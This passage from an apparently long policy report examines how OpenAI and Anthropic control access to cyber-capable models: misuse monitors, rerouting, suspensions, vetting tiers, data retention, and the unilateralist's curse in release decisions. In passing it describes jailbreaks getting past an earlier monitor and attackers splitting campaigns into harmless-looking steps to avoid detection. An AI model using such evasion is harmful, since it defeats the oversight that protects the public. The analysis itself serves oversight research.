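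OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) helps explain why the API was harder. Codex users had to log in, and OpenAI tracked risky behaviour by account, with strikes and expert reviews. Users had the model's cyber abilities by default, but those who often used the riskier ones had to verify their identity to keep them. This works well if each account belongs to one person, but an API account may have thousands of people behind it. OpenAI therefore planned to let API customers attach a "safety identifier", a code for each end user, to their requests.

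The delay left other ways to use the model open. On 9 February, 15 days before the model reached OpenAI's API, GitHub (2026) began offering it in another company's product, GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, though business customers' administrators had to switch it on first. Codex also allowed plenty of automation. Irregular, a security lab that tested the model for OpenAI, ran it through Codex's command-line version with the approval steps turned off, for up to 1,000 turns on each challenge. The delay kept companies from building the model into their own software through OpenAI's API, but a single attacker with a paid account could already run it unattended, under OpenAI's monitoring.

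OpenAI also delayed API access to GPT-5.5, though much more briefly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) announced the model for ChatGPT and Codex on 23 April and said that "API deployments require different safeguards". OpenAI added it to the API the next day. OpenAI seems to have used these delays to prepare the API's safeguards, rather than treating the API as a channel that should never carry such a model.

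### What happens to a suspicious request

OpenAI used a two-stage monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex. A fast classifier picked out anything to do with cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then rated how dangerous it was. OpenAI tested the second stage on a deliberately hard set of examples, including jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version. It caught 88.8% of the risky answers, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged were actually risky. That second figure would be different in ordinary use, but OpenAI acknowledged accepting more false alarms to miss fewer attacks.

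During the GPT-5.3-Codex period, OpenAI could send traffic that the monitor flagged as high-risk to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, at first only a test version of the command-line tool told users about the switch, and OpenAI promised notices in its other versions within days. Until then, a programmer could have asked for a security review, received an answer from GPT-5.2 that missed a flaw, and assumed that the stronger model had found none.

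Users could report a mistake from inside the tool, or regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI planned to check single requests instead of whole accounts in most cases, which would make false alarms less disruptive. One customer complained in the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* that false alarms were locking people out. OpenAI expected the checks to affect a very small portion of traffic, but neither it nor the customer gave figures.

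API customers face different rules. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, as of 25 November 2026, a customer whose suspicious traffic passed a certain level could temporarily lose access to the models OpenAI rates High or Critical, and its requests would return an error. Unlike a silent switch to another model, an error lets the customer's software detect that something has gone wrong.

If a customer labels its users with safety identifiers, OpenAI may suspend only the person responsible, after warnings and a human review. Without identifiers, it may suspend the whole organisation. This gives customers a strong reason to label their users, but a small company that hasn't read the rule could lose the model because of one employee. Since 23 June, OpenAI has offered a dashboard that shows customers their blocked requests by identifier. The rules refer to a seven-day period of limited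 access, and a customer who needs the model back sooner has to contact OpenAI support.

### Approval for one project and one model

Approval for OpenAI's Daybreak applies only to the channel for which it was granted. Under the November rules, Blue tier approval covers only the named person or service, workspace or API project, model, and product surface (the particular tool or interface).

In Codex, an approved user has to turn on a Daybreak switch, which is off by default. In the API, the organisation's owner has to enable Daybreak for each project, and for newer models, the customer's software must also specify the right tier in each request. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* lists the company's specialist cyber models as available through the Responses API but not through the Chat Completions API. API customers can use GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses they have registered.

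These limits make a stolen password or key less useful and help keep the less restricted models out of products that customers sell. But they also make refusals harder to interpret, because a defender may not be able to tell whether the model refused the request as harmful or an administrator missed a setting. OpenAI's November troubleshooting guide lists both causes, along with system-level checks that may block, slow or reroute requests even from approved users.

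A user can also lose approval through no fault of their own. In the same guide, OpenAI apologised for a technical error in its verification process that had removed Daybreak Blue from some individual accounts. It invited those people to reapply but did not promise to restore their access. More generally, if someone remains ineligible after an identity check, OpenAI's support staff can't override the decision or give details of the checks behind it.

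Anthropic's approvals are narrow too. *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email it sent to a customer in September, limits the approval to one organisation's account and the uses described in the application. Anthropic still blocks command servers for controlling hacked machines, mass data theft and ransomware.

### Agents act on other systems

With an agent, the developer has to worry about what the model does as well as what it writes. Suppose a bank authorises a test of one server, and the agent finds a password there that also opens a supplier's server. Using the password on the supplier's server would exceed the agent's authorisation, even though the original request was lawful.

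In February, OpenAI ran cloud-based Codex agents in isolated containers with network access off by default, though users could turn it on. Its newer Agents API, in public beta by autumn 2026, lets customers build their own agents. On 29 September, OpenAI added a web browser that it hosts for these agents to use. The customer's software handles sign-in and approves access to websites.

A customer picks the Daybreak tier once for an agent's whole session. OpenAI tells customers that its approval doesn't set the limits of the job, and that they should check each sensitive action against those limits before the agent takes it. It also tells them to have a person approve unclear cases, restrict the agent's network access, keep logs, and stop work if no reviewer is available. This is good advice, and the customer is the one who knows what the bank agreed to. However, it leaves the most important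 safeguard to the customer, who can have OpenAI's approval without putting that safeguard in place.

### Models on other companies' clouds

Many companies buy AI models through a cloud company they already use. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* state that Amazon hosts and manages one such service, Bedrock, and that Google does the same for Vertex AI. Anthropic's staff can look into a suspicious request on these services only if the cloud company's systems allow it.

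In July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* offered the company's Cyber Verification Program to customers on Microsoft Foundry, but not to those on Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. By October, Google's cloud customers could join if they turned on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and region they used. Anthropic explained that most Bedrock customers still could not join because Bedrock did not support human review of automated safety alerts. This was still the case on 2 December.

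A Bedrock customer could join only with an exemption from Anthropic's data retention rules, even though Anthropic keeps even less information about exempt customers. Presumably it grants exemptions to organisations it already trusts, and so worries less about reviewing what they do.

Amazon's customers can also buy Claude through another service, Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic offers all three tiers of the programme. A security team could therefore be turned away on one Amazon service and accepted on the other. Coding tools and other products built on Claude can offer the two lower tiers, but not the top tier, which is for testing systems such as power grids.

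OpenAI was less restrictive than Anthropic on Bedrock, where most customers could not get Anthropic's programme. OpenAI's models became available there on 1 June, and by November approved customers could use Bedrock for Daybreak Blue and the specialist model GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to OpenAI. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to help with attacks. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's instructions listed only Codex and the Responses API.

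### Zero data retention and open weights

Security teams have good reasons to want zero data retention. Their requests may contain private code and details of unfixed flaws, and a stored copy would be valuable to a thief.

Developers have good reasons to keep records. OpenAI's February system card argued that the most serious cyber risks are easier to judge from a whole campaign than from single actions, and warned that an attacker could split a campaign into small steps that each look fairly harmless. A live filter can check every step as it arrives, but without records the developer may never notice that the steps belong together.

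In April, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, the application form for its verification programme, excluded organisations with zero data retention. By July, they could join by setting up a separate workspace with retention turned on. According to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, Anthropic also began requiring 30 days of retention on 9 June for every user of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on every platform, even where a customer had a zero-retention agreement. This affected far more people than the verification programme, because Fable was Anthropic's model for the general public.

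Anthropic then proposed a compromise, developed with more than 100 customers and its cloud partners. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Anthropic still runs the software that looks for misuse. Customers can also hold the encryption keys and choose fully automated review, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

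The system was not yet generally available on 2 December, and in the meantime Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable without retention. Customers with this exemption could also use the verification programme for work on their own systems. Some organisations could therefore use Mythos with fewer cyber safeguards while Anthropic stored no record of what they did. The risk may be small if Anthropic chose these organisations carefully, but without those records it lacked the evidence to show whether it did.

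OpenAI approves customers for zero retention and for Daybreak separately. Under the November API rules, it applies extra checks to each request from a zero-retention customer, and an error can cut off an answer partway through. Zero-retention projects that use GPT-6 Cyber must also set up a system called Private Safety Processing.

A developer that offers zero data retention can still run live checks and suspend customers. It can do neither when people run a model from openly released weights, so once it has released a cyber-capable model this way, the stricter rules on its other channels bind only people who choose to use those channels.

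### The same request through four channels

Suppose a bank hires a ten-person security firm and gives it written permission to attack a test server. The firm wants a model to write a working exploit for a published flaw, to test whether the bank's patch works. It already has approval for OpenAI's Daybreak Red and Anthropic's Red Team Access. Under the rules of late November and early December 2026, these conditions would apply to its request.

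| Channel | Checks | Records | If something blocks the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | The tester needs permission in the approved workspace and must turn on Daybreak; OpenAI's monitors still run | OpenAI, unless the firm has separate retention terms | The workspace owner checks the settings, then the firm sends the details to OpenAI's support staff |
| OpenAI API | The firm must use the approved project and model and request the Red tier | OpenAI, sorted by tester if the firm labels them; the firm can see blocked requests on a dashboard | The software receives an error; a suspension may cover one tester or the whole firm, and support staff may end it early |
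| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | The firm can't use its approval without a retention exemption, and needs a second approval for client work | With the exemption, none at Anthropic | The firm asks its account team about an exemption, or moves to Claude Platform on AWS |
| Open-weight model on the firm's computers | Only the model's own training to refuse | The firm's logs, if it keeps any | The firm retrains the model or tries another |

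The bank's permission makes the request lawful, but none of the published procedures has the developer read the bank's letter. Both companies vet the firm in advance, tell it to work only with authorisation, and watch for signs of abuse. A developer could hardly check the paperwork for every test, but without that check, a dishonest employee at an approved firm could send the same request about a server the firm has no permission to attack.

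The two companies also have different rules for client work. OpenAI lets approved users test a system they don't own if they have explicit permission, but they can't give clients access to Daybreak itself. Anthropic requires a separate application for each service a firm offers and decides in about a week. An approved firm may give clients only finished work that its staff have reviewed. In October, Anthropic was not yet accepting applications for products that clients use themselves, but by 2 December it had opened applications for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output.

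No shared standard settles several questions that the firm would run into:

- Should a cyber-capable model reach the API later than a chat product or coding tool? OpenAI has waited 19 days in one case and one day in another.
- Must the developer tell users when a weaker model answers? Anthropic did so when it launched Fable 5, while OpenAI at first told only people with a test version of its tool.
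- Who reviews safety alerts when another company hosts the model? Anthropic kept most Bedrock customers out of its programme over this, while OpenAI offered GPT-5.6-Cyber there.
- How long should developers keep records, and who should hold them? Anthropic's answer changed several times between April and December.
- Does one company's vetting count with another? The firm had to apply to OpenAI and Anthropic separately, and each wanted its own evidence.
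- Who decides an appeal? At OpenAI the firm writes to support staff, and at Anthropic it can reapply after seven days, so in both cases the company that refused the firm also reviews the refusal.

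## In what sense is a company's release choice public policy?

When OpenAI or Anthropic denies a security firm access to a model, no law changes and the firm can still use other tools. But Elly Rostoum, writing for the think tank CEPA, describes Anthropic as "behaving like a regulator" because it set the terms on which others could use Mythos Preview and learn what the model had found. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) makes the broader claim that AI developers and online platforms hold "de facto public authority without the ordinary pathways of public authorization".

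Calling release choices de facto public policy implies both that they function as public rules and that they lack what would make such rules legitimate. Comparing a developer with a real public authority helps to test both claims.

### What a developer decides, and for whom

The closest public counterpart to a company's release decision is export control. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which sensitive goods and technologies can go abroad, and to whom.

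| What the rule settles | Export-control authority | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Licenses particular exports to particular recipients | Approves people and organisations after checking identity, purpose and risk |
| When they get it | Makes the exporter wait for a licence before shipping | Gives chosen users a head start of days or months |
| Where | Sets different rules for different destinations | Serves some countries and not others |
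| What they can do with it | Attaches conditions to the licence | Bans some uses, caps the number of users and demands security measures |
| What happens if they break the rules | Fines, bans on exporting, or prosecution | Blocked requests, suspension, or removal from the programme |
| How they can challenge a decision | Formal appeal to a senior official | New application, or a message to support staff |

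The territorial rules look most like government policy. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended its ban on customers in places such as China to companies elsewhere under Chinese control, including any more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based there. Sanctions law uses similar ownership tests. Anthropic's main reason, which a foreign ministry might also give, was that authoritarian governments can force such companies to share data or help their intelligence services. It also had a commercial reason, since the companies could use its models to train competing ones.

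Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that no US AI company had previously limited such sales, and that an Anthropic executive estimated the lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group had no say in the rule and could meet its terms only through a change of ownership.

Release decisions also affect people who never deal with the developer. Suppose a hospital's record system has a serious flaw. If the system's maker has early access to a capable model, it may fix the flaw before an attacker finds it. Without that access, the flaw will probably remain longer. The patients bear the risk in both cases, and few of them will have heard of Glasswing or Daybreak.

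Nearly every business decision affects outsiders, as a carmaker's choice of brakes affects pedestrians, so that effect alone does not make a decision public policy. The access programmes differ because the developers choose recipients partly for the effect on outsiders. When Anthropic chose new partners in June, it considered how many people an attack on each could hurt. In August, it set aside $35 million in credits for groups that secure open-source software, much of which people use without paying anyone. OpenAI considers whether an applicant can strengthen the wider "cybersecurity ecosystem", and it warns that buying its products does not guarantee access to Daybreak.

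*Beyond Training* (2026) also treats OpenAI's ordinary usage tiers as a kind of licensing, but customers move up these tiers by spending money, from $5 for the first paid tier to $1,000 for the fifth. Sellers usually ration products this way. Under Daybreak, OpenAI rations access by its own judgement of risk and public benefit, which is much closer to what a licensing authority does.

### What a public authority has that a developer lacks

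Congress gave BIS its powers in the Export Controls Act of 2018 (govinfo), but no legislature asked Anthropic or OpenAI to decide who could use a cyber-capable model. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton, a security practitioner, compares Anthropic's checks with those that banks run on their customers. Both Anthropic and banks look for unusual activity and examine people in riskier lines of work more closely. The law requires banks to run these checks, but Helton could not tell whether Anthropic was acting out of concern for safety or to protect itself from liability.

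A legal mandate matters because voters can elect people to change it. It does much less for people abroad, since a hospital patient in Nairobi, for example, can't vote for either the US Congress or Anthropic's board.

BIS also has to give reasons. Under its *Denial of license applications*, BIS must notify an applicant in writing within five days of deciding to refuse. The notice must include the legal basis, the specific considerations behind the decision (as far as national security allows), any changes that might lead BIS to reconsider, and whom to contact. OpenAI and Anthropic publish general criteria, but neither promises refused applicants such an explanation. Anthropic does tell applicants what evidence to prepare. While it reviews a request for a high tier, it also grants any lower tier the applicant qualifies for.

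The companies do better on speed. BIS has 14 days to answer a request to classify a product and 30 days to give an advisory opinion. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks. The comparison is rough because the requests are of different kinds. Anthropic also sets its own targets and can miss them without consequence. It already warns that high demand is delaying Red Team reviews.

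People also expect a public authority to treat like cases alike. In April, OpenAI said it wanted to avoid "arbitrarily deciding" who gets access for legitimate use. Under its November rules, Daybreak Red is open only to organisations, except that some individuals may have access "as an exception". Other individuals can't apply for access. There may be good reasons for each exception, but a researcher without access can't find out what they were.

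Critics object most to the lack of independent review. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) says that outsiders to most laboratories can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates leading AI laboratories' voluntary commitments as failing on accountability, because the laboratories report on themselves and the people affected by their deployment decisions cannot contest those decisions. That verdict is now somewhat too harsh, since the paper dates from April, before the EU could enforce its AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. Still, neither company's access rules let a refused applicant appeal to an outside body. The US government helps Anthropic review applications for its highest tier, but it takes part in the original decision, so a refused applicant has nobody new to appeal to.

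Export control is a weak standard for independent review, however. BIS's *Appeals and Judicial Review* sets out a formal appeal, but an older version of BIS's rules shows that the appeal goes to an Under Secretary in the same department. Congress also exempted most export-control decisions from the general law on how agencies must act and how courts review them, as civic-source's *50 U.S.C. § 4821* shows. In 1991 ACUS, a federal body that advises on administrative procedure, called an earlier version of this exemption unnecessary and urged Congress to repeal it, but Congress put a similar one in the 2018 act. So although a company that BIS refuses will know much more about why than one that OpenAI refuses, it may not find it much easier to get an independent judge to review the decision.

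### Who objects to private control

*After Mythos*, from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), praises Anthropic's restraint in April but argues that the deployment of dangerous models should not rest on "a developer's unilateral judgment", since little would compel the next developer to act the same way. It adds that a company's own framework may not constrain it much either. Some critics said OpenAI's framework required safeguards that were missing when the company released GPT-5.3-Codex. ARI treats this as an allegation, but no outside body was responsible for settling it.

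An essay published by Aspen Digital is more concerned with who gets early access. Its authors accept that developers have broad rights over their own products, but they see three risks in leaving the choice entirely to them:

- **Gaps in coverage.** Power grids, phone networks and banks run on different software and equipment, and no single company knows all of it. A sector that the developer overlooks may stay vulnerable until similar models become widely available.
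- **Market distortion.** An excluded organisation can't tell whether it lost out because of risk, relevance or relationships. Meanwhile, a competitor with access gains a commercial advantage.
- **Speed without coordination.** Developers may release capabilities faster than defenders can absorb them, which raises costs and can slow down the repairs.

The risk of gaps seems the most clearly tied to private choice. Anthropic added water, power and communications providers in June, which suggests that its April list had left gaps. Poor coordination is different, because a government could also grant access faster than people can fix what they find. Wider access could even make coordination worse.

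All four authors work for Comcast, a large US cable and internet company with an interest in early access. They name communications networks first among the systems that a developer might overlook, and their proposed five-question scheme includes a risk-based eligibility rule that would probably favour a company like theirs. This interest doesn't make the three risks less real, but it is a reason to check whether their criteria would also help a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software.

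OpenAI has conceded much of the general point. Its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote on 9 September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing the most serious risks. He called the result a "fragmented system of private governance" and asked for mandatory national requirements.

Lehane's statement carries some weight because companies rarely describe their own discretion as a problem. But he was writing about safety rules in general, not about who gets into Daybreak. OpenAI would also benefit from rules that bind its rivals, so the statement is better evidence of the current situation than of what OpenAI would give up.

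### Lessig and Klonick on private rules

Long before AI models could find software flaws, legal scholars were asking whether private companies can govern. *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* (2000) argues that code regulates people because it sets the terms on which they can act online, and that private interests take government's place if it steps aside.

OpenAI lets API customers reach GPT-6 Cyber only from registered internet addresses. Requests from any other address fail, so a customer can't ignore the rule and hope that no inspector notices, as a person could with an ordinary licence condition.

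Code can also enforce a rule that users don't know about. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, at Fable 5's launch Anthropic told users when a cyber or biology safeguard had switched them to an older model, but not when the safeguard against distillation had done so. After researchers objected, Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible. Until then, users had no way of noticing these switches, so they could hardly have contested individual ones.

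Lessig's theory explains how access controls govern behaviour, but not which of them are important enough to need public control. All software regulates in his sense, even a web form that rejects phone numbers with spaces.

Klonick (2018) gives a more demanding test in *The New Governors*. She used interviews and internal documents to study how Facebook, Twitter and YouTube decide which posts to remove, and concluded that the platforms are systems of governance. They have a central body, a set of rules, and procedures for judging cases before and after publication. They revise the rules under outside pressure and must keep users happy to make money.

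Anthropic and OpenAI fit most of this description. Both have detailed rules, vet people before giving them access and monitor them afterwards, and Anthropic's reversal over Fable shows that outside pressure can work. The last feature fits badly, because many of the people a bad release decision would hurt are not users. Klonick thought platform users had little power beyond leaving or getting governments, the press or campaigners to help. The hospital's patients were never customers, so they can't even leave. If anything, the case for calling AI developers unaccountable is stronger than Klonick's case about platforms.

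Klonick also found an advantage in private governance, because platforms stand between the state and the people who post, and have often resisted government requests to take material down. Anthropic similarly refused to give the Pentagon full access to its models. According to Fortune (2026), the company objected to language that would have allowed their use for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which limited the use of its products by military agencies and defence contractors, and the dispute was still unresolved in June. Because companies can refuse the government as well as the public, people who distrust the government may well prefer to leave decisions about access with companies.

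### The defence of company discretion

Companies normally have the right not to sell. Nobody would object if a chemical supplier turned away a buyer who seemed to be planning a bomb, and Anthropic owed nobody a copy of Mythos. That does not make its choice of customers a private matter, because a lawful decision can still determine which hospitals and banks get protection first. The right to refuse also weakens when people can't easily do without a product, which is why many countries limit how electricity and telephone companies choose their customers. Cyber-capable models were not necessary in this way in April 2026, when most defenders had never used one, but they could become so if attackers use them routinely.

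Defenders of the companies can also point out that limiting access to Mythos was better than selling it to everyone. That looks clearly right, given that Anthropic did not yet have safeguards it trusted. Even the critics mostly agree. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* says that we should be relieved by Anthropic's choice, but adds that relief is not the same as protection and mentions reports that unauthorised users had got hold of Mythos anyway.

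But Anthropic had a third option: it could have kept Mythos restricted and also published its entry requirements, as it did six months later. It may have needed those months to learn which requirements worked. Even so, restraint is a much better reason for a small programme than for unpublished criteria. Just Security also raises a question that praise for Anthropic's decision does not answer: what would happen if the next such model came from a company that preferred a fast, broad release, or one that published its weights?

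A stronger argument is that the developer has trained and tested the model, and often sees new dangers before anyone else. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, accepts that developers should therefore have a strong say in whether a dangerous capability is released at all. But developers know much less about the circumstances in which people will use it, such as a customer's contracts, local laws and the damage a mistake would do. Wang calls the resulting danger "authority without consequence", and would leave the final decision on a particular action to the organisation that has to answer for it.

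Anthropic was probably the best judge of how well Mythos could write exploits, but it had no special knowledge of which water company ran the oldest software or which hospital most needed help. A developer's expertise therefore supports its decision to restrict a model much better than its choice of who gets access.

The strength of the defence that rivals offer alternatives depends heavily on the date. Evaluations cited in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* put Mythos Preview well ahead of every other model during the first months of Glasswing. GLM-5.2, one of the best Chinese models, got less than half of Mythos Preview's score on ExploitBench. The UK AI Security Institute found that the leading Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as US models released four to seven months earlier. An organisation that Anthropic left out in April therefore had only weaker models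 to turn to.

By November some applicants had more choice, but competition does little for independent researchers who test systems by attacking them. They can't apply for the offensive tier at either company, because both accept only organisations.

This defence is also hard to combine with the previous one about restraint. If a refused applicant can easily get the same capability elsewhere, the refusal does little harm but also little to protect the public. Both defences can hold only if rivals also vet people well, so that honest applicants can find another supplier but criminals can't.

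Release decisions can be policy even if they aren't law. Perhaps the most basic objection to calling them policy is that the companies have no coercive power. Neither can fine anyone, search an office or forbid people to look for flaws by hand. Someone who breaks export-control law can go to prison, while someone who breaks Anthropic's rules loses an account. This is a good reason not to call release decisions law, but policy covers more than coercion. A health ministry that decides who gets a scarce vaccine first is making policy without forcing anyone to do anything. The developers, though private companies, were also deciding who would get scarce protection first.

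Finally, a government might not make release decisions any better than companies do. Rostoum suggests that the companies may not have wanted this authority, but that someone has to exercise it. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, argues that the US government's interventions in June created an "ad hoc licensing regime", with standards devised in secret and little room to contest its judgement. This is a serious problem for any comparison between companies and an ideal regulator, especially as courts already review ordinary export controls so little.

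However, critics also fault the companies for secrecy and unchecked discretion, so Rinehart's complaint is a better argument for open procedures than for company control. OpenAI and Anthropic could send refused applicants a letter like the one BIS has to send, and let an outside panel hear appeals, without any new law. They would still have no public mandate, but a refused security firm would know what to fix and could appeal to someone outside the company.

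## What does theory predict when each developer decides alone?

When several companies can each release a dangerous capability, the least worried of them decides for everyone. The others may all hold back and still fail to prevent its release.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any member can take an action that affects everybody. All the members want what is best for the world, but each has to estimate, with some error, whether the action would do more good than harm. If the action is harmful, most members will see that, but the larger the group, the more likely it is that somebody has overestimated the benefits by enough to go ahead. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two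 wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same and had not, but Austin expected that a few rabbits could do little harm.

Suppose five developers independently judge whether a harmful release is safe, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly deciding that it is. The probability that all five hold back is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the probability that at least one releases the model is about 67%.

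If the developers voted and followed the majority, the group would decide wrongly only if at least three of them made the same mistake, which happens about 6% of the time.

Requiring all five to agree would make harmful releases even rarer, but it would also block good ones. Suppose a release would be beneficial and each developer has a 20% chance of wrongly wanting to withhold it. If all five must agree, the release happens only 33% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and give UN Security Council vetoes as an example.

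| Rule for five developers | A harmful release happens | A beneficial release happens |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can release | 67% | Over 99.9% |
| A majority must agree | 6% | 94% |
| All must agree | 0.03% | 33% |

Majority rule does well in both columns, but the best rule depends on the stakes. If harmful and beneficial releases are equally common, unanimity is better than majority rule only when a harmful release does more than about 11 times as much harm as a beneficial one does good. A ratio that high is easy to imagine for a model that helps people make a pandemic virus, and harder to imagine for one that finds flaws in web browsers.

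### When developers make the same mistakes

The figures in the table hold only if the developers make mistakes independently. If all five always reached the same judgement, they would release a harmful model 20% of the time under any of the rules. If they shared one judgement half the time and judged separately the other half, the chance of a harmful release would be about 44% if anyone can act alone and 13% under majority rule. Shared judgement makes acting alone less dangerous than the simple formula would predict, but it also makes a vote less useful.

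Real developers are probably somewhere in between. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a weakness in its tests could mislead both companies. But a company that sells hosted access and a company that publishes weights have different reasons to be optimistic, and shared tests won't remove those reasons.

The 20% also depends on how harmful the release is. In the paper's model, each estimate is the true value of the action plus a random error, so fewer developers misjudge a very harmful release. With five developers and normally distributed errors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 58% if the harm equals one standard deviation of the error, 11% at two, and less than 1% at three. The curse is therefore worst for mildly harmful releases. This is fairly reassuring about catastrophes, as long as developers' errors don't grow with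 the stakes, which they might for a model unlike any before it.

A harmful release becomes more likely with each company that catches up, because each one could make a mistake. With the same 20% error rate, a single developer makes the harmful release 20% of the time, but at least one of ten developers makes it 89% of the time.

The model assumes that one release decides the outcome for everyone, which is about right for open weights. But a developer that hosts its model can withdraw it, and Bostrom and colleagues expect the curse to be milder when people can undo the action. The model also assumes that everyone acts for the common good. Companies earn money from releases, so they probably err towards releasing, which would make the problem worse than the model predicts.

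### Caution without coordination

A developer can reduce the curse without talking to the others. In auctions, the winner is often the bidder who has most overestimated the item's value, so sensible bidders bid less than their own estimate. Similarly, a developer can ask what it should believe if it turns out to be the only one that thinks a release is safe. Bostrom and colleagues work out an example in which the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1. With two developers, each should release only if it estimates the benefit to be above 0.54, and with four, the threshold rises to 1. To apply this rule, each developer has to know roughly how many others could act and expect them to follow it too.

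More generally, the paper proposes a principle of conformity: people in this position should become less likely to act alone, by whatever amount would remove the group's bias. They could follow existing laws or customs, hold a vote, or act only if they think a majority would approve. Each option has problems. If every country makes its own law, the most permissive country decides for the rest. A vote among those able to act leaves out everyone else whom the action affects. It also leaves out anyone who chose not to develop the ability because they thought it too dangerous, so a vote among the makers of cyber-capable models would probably lean towards release. (Proposals for joint decisions between AI developers have to deal with both problems.)

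The paper also raises an objection to its own principle. Much of what we now count as progress began with people who acted against the views of nearly everyone around them. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, though most of the colleagues who could have leaked them presumably thought that doing so was wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply, emphasises the paper's concession that history does not clearly favour conformity.

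Bostrom and colleagues answer that we may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that past societies may have suppressed independent action so strongly that the curse only brought it closer to the right level. The second answer doesn't obviously apply to AI companies, which compete to release models and face no such suppression. The objection seems stronger for leaks like Ellsberg's than for open weights, which, like the rabbits, can't be recalled once released.

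### Whom does withholding delay?

Withholding a model protects people only from attackers who can't get a similar capability some other way. The analysis so far has left this out, counting withholding as a success whenever nobody else releases, but Commey's welfare model starts from it. Possible substitutes include stealing the model's weights, buying access through an intermediary, training a copy on the model's answers, and using a rival's model.

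The model has three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the means to look for substitutes. Opportunistic attackers have few resources and mostly use what is easy to get. Defenders are scattered software maintainers and organisations, many of them small.

Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers and defenders each find a substitute at a constant rate. The baseline rates are 0.95 a year for the attackers and 0.70 for the defenders, so the average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. At a rate of λ, the chance of finding a substitute within t years is 1 − e^(−λt), which for one year is 61% for the attackers and 50% for the defenders.

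If the developer had released the model at the start, everyone would have had it. Over one year, release therefore adds 39 percentage points of access for sophisticated attackers and 50 for defenders. In general, restriction leaves whichever side finds substitutes faster with more access over time. With other numbers, this result counts against release. If attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, release adds 82 points for attackers and only 22 for defenders.

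These are averages. Even at the baseline rates, a defender gets a substitute before a sophisticated attacker about 42% of the time.

### Why the comparison does not favour release

The comparison of 50 with 39 does not by itself justify publishing the model, because it leaves out opportunistic attackers, who have almost no way of finding a substitute while the developer withholds the model.

| Group | Has a substitute after one year | Access that release adds |
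|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | Close to 0% | Close to 100 points |

The comparison also assumes that access is equally useful to everyone. At the baseline rates, if the model is more than about 1.3 times as useful to a sophisticated attacker as to a defender, release adds more to attackers' capability than to defenders' over the year. Commey adds a one-time penalty because publishing weights is irreversible.

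Commey then compares four policies with all of these gains and losses included. At the baseline values, giving selected defenders the model first and publishing it later ranks best, closely followed by publishing it at once with safeguards. Permanent controlled access ranks third, and publishing with minimal restrictions ranks last. The calculated best head start for defenders is 1.72 years, but Commey capped the head start at two years and warns against treating the figure as a recommendation.

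The ranking changes with the assumptions. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of them, and immediate release with safeguards came first in 44%, the defender-first policy in 31%, controlled access in 18% and minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares depend on which values Commey chose to try, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access came first 8% of the time with a narrower range of values and 32% with a wider one.

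How often controlled access was the best choice depended more on the size of the opportunistic threat than on how quickly sophisticated attackers found substitutes. Controlled access was best in only 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse, and in 38% in the highest. Its share fell only from 25% to 13% when sophisticated attackers found substitutes quickly rather than slowly. A developer deciding whether to withhold a model should therefore give at least as much weight to the damage opportunistic misuse would do as to how soon sophisticated attackers will find a substitute. Nobody has measured either, and Commey presents all the baseline values as illustrative assumptions.

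Commey's model assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. This fits 2026 poorly, because a company that publishes a capable open-weight model gives it to both sides on the same day. Commey acknowledges that the main model leaves out such shared events, and explores a variant in which both sides get the weights together but need time to use them. In that variant, immediate release with safeguards beats a head start for defenders only if defenders put the weights to use faster than sophisticated attackers do. That is a demanding condition, because generating possible attacks often takes less work than checking every patch.

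### When a head start is useful

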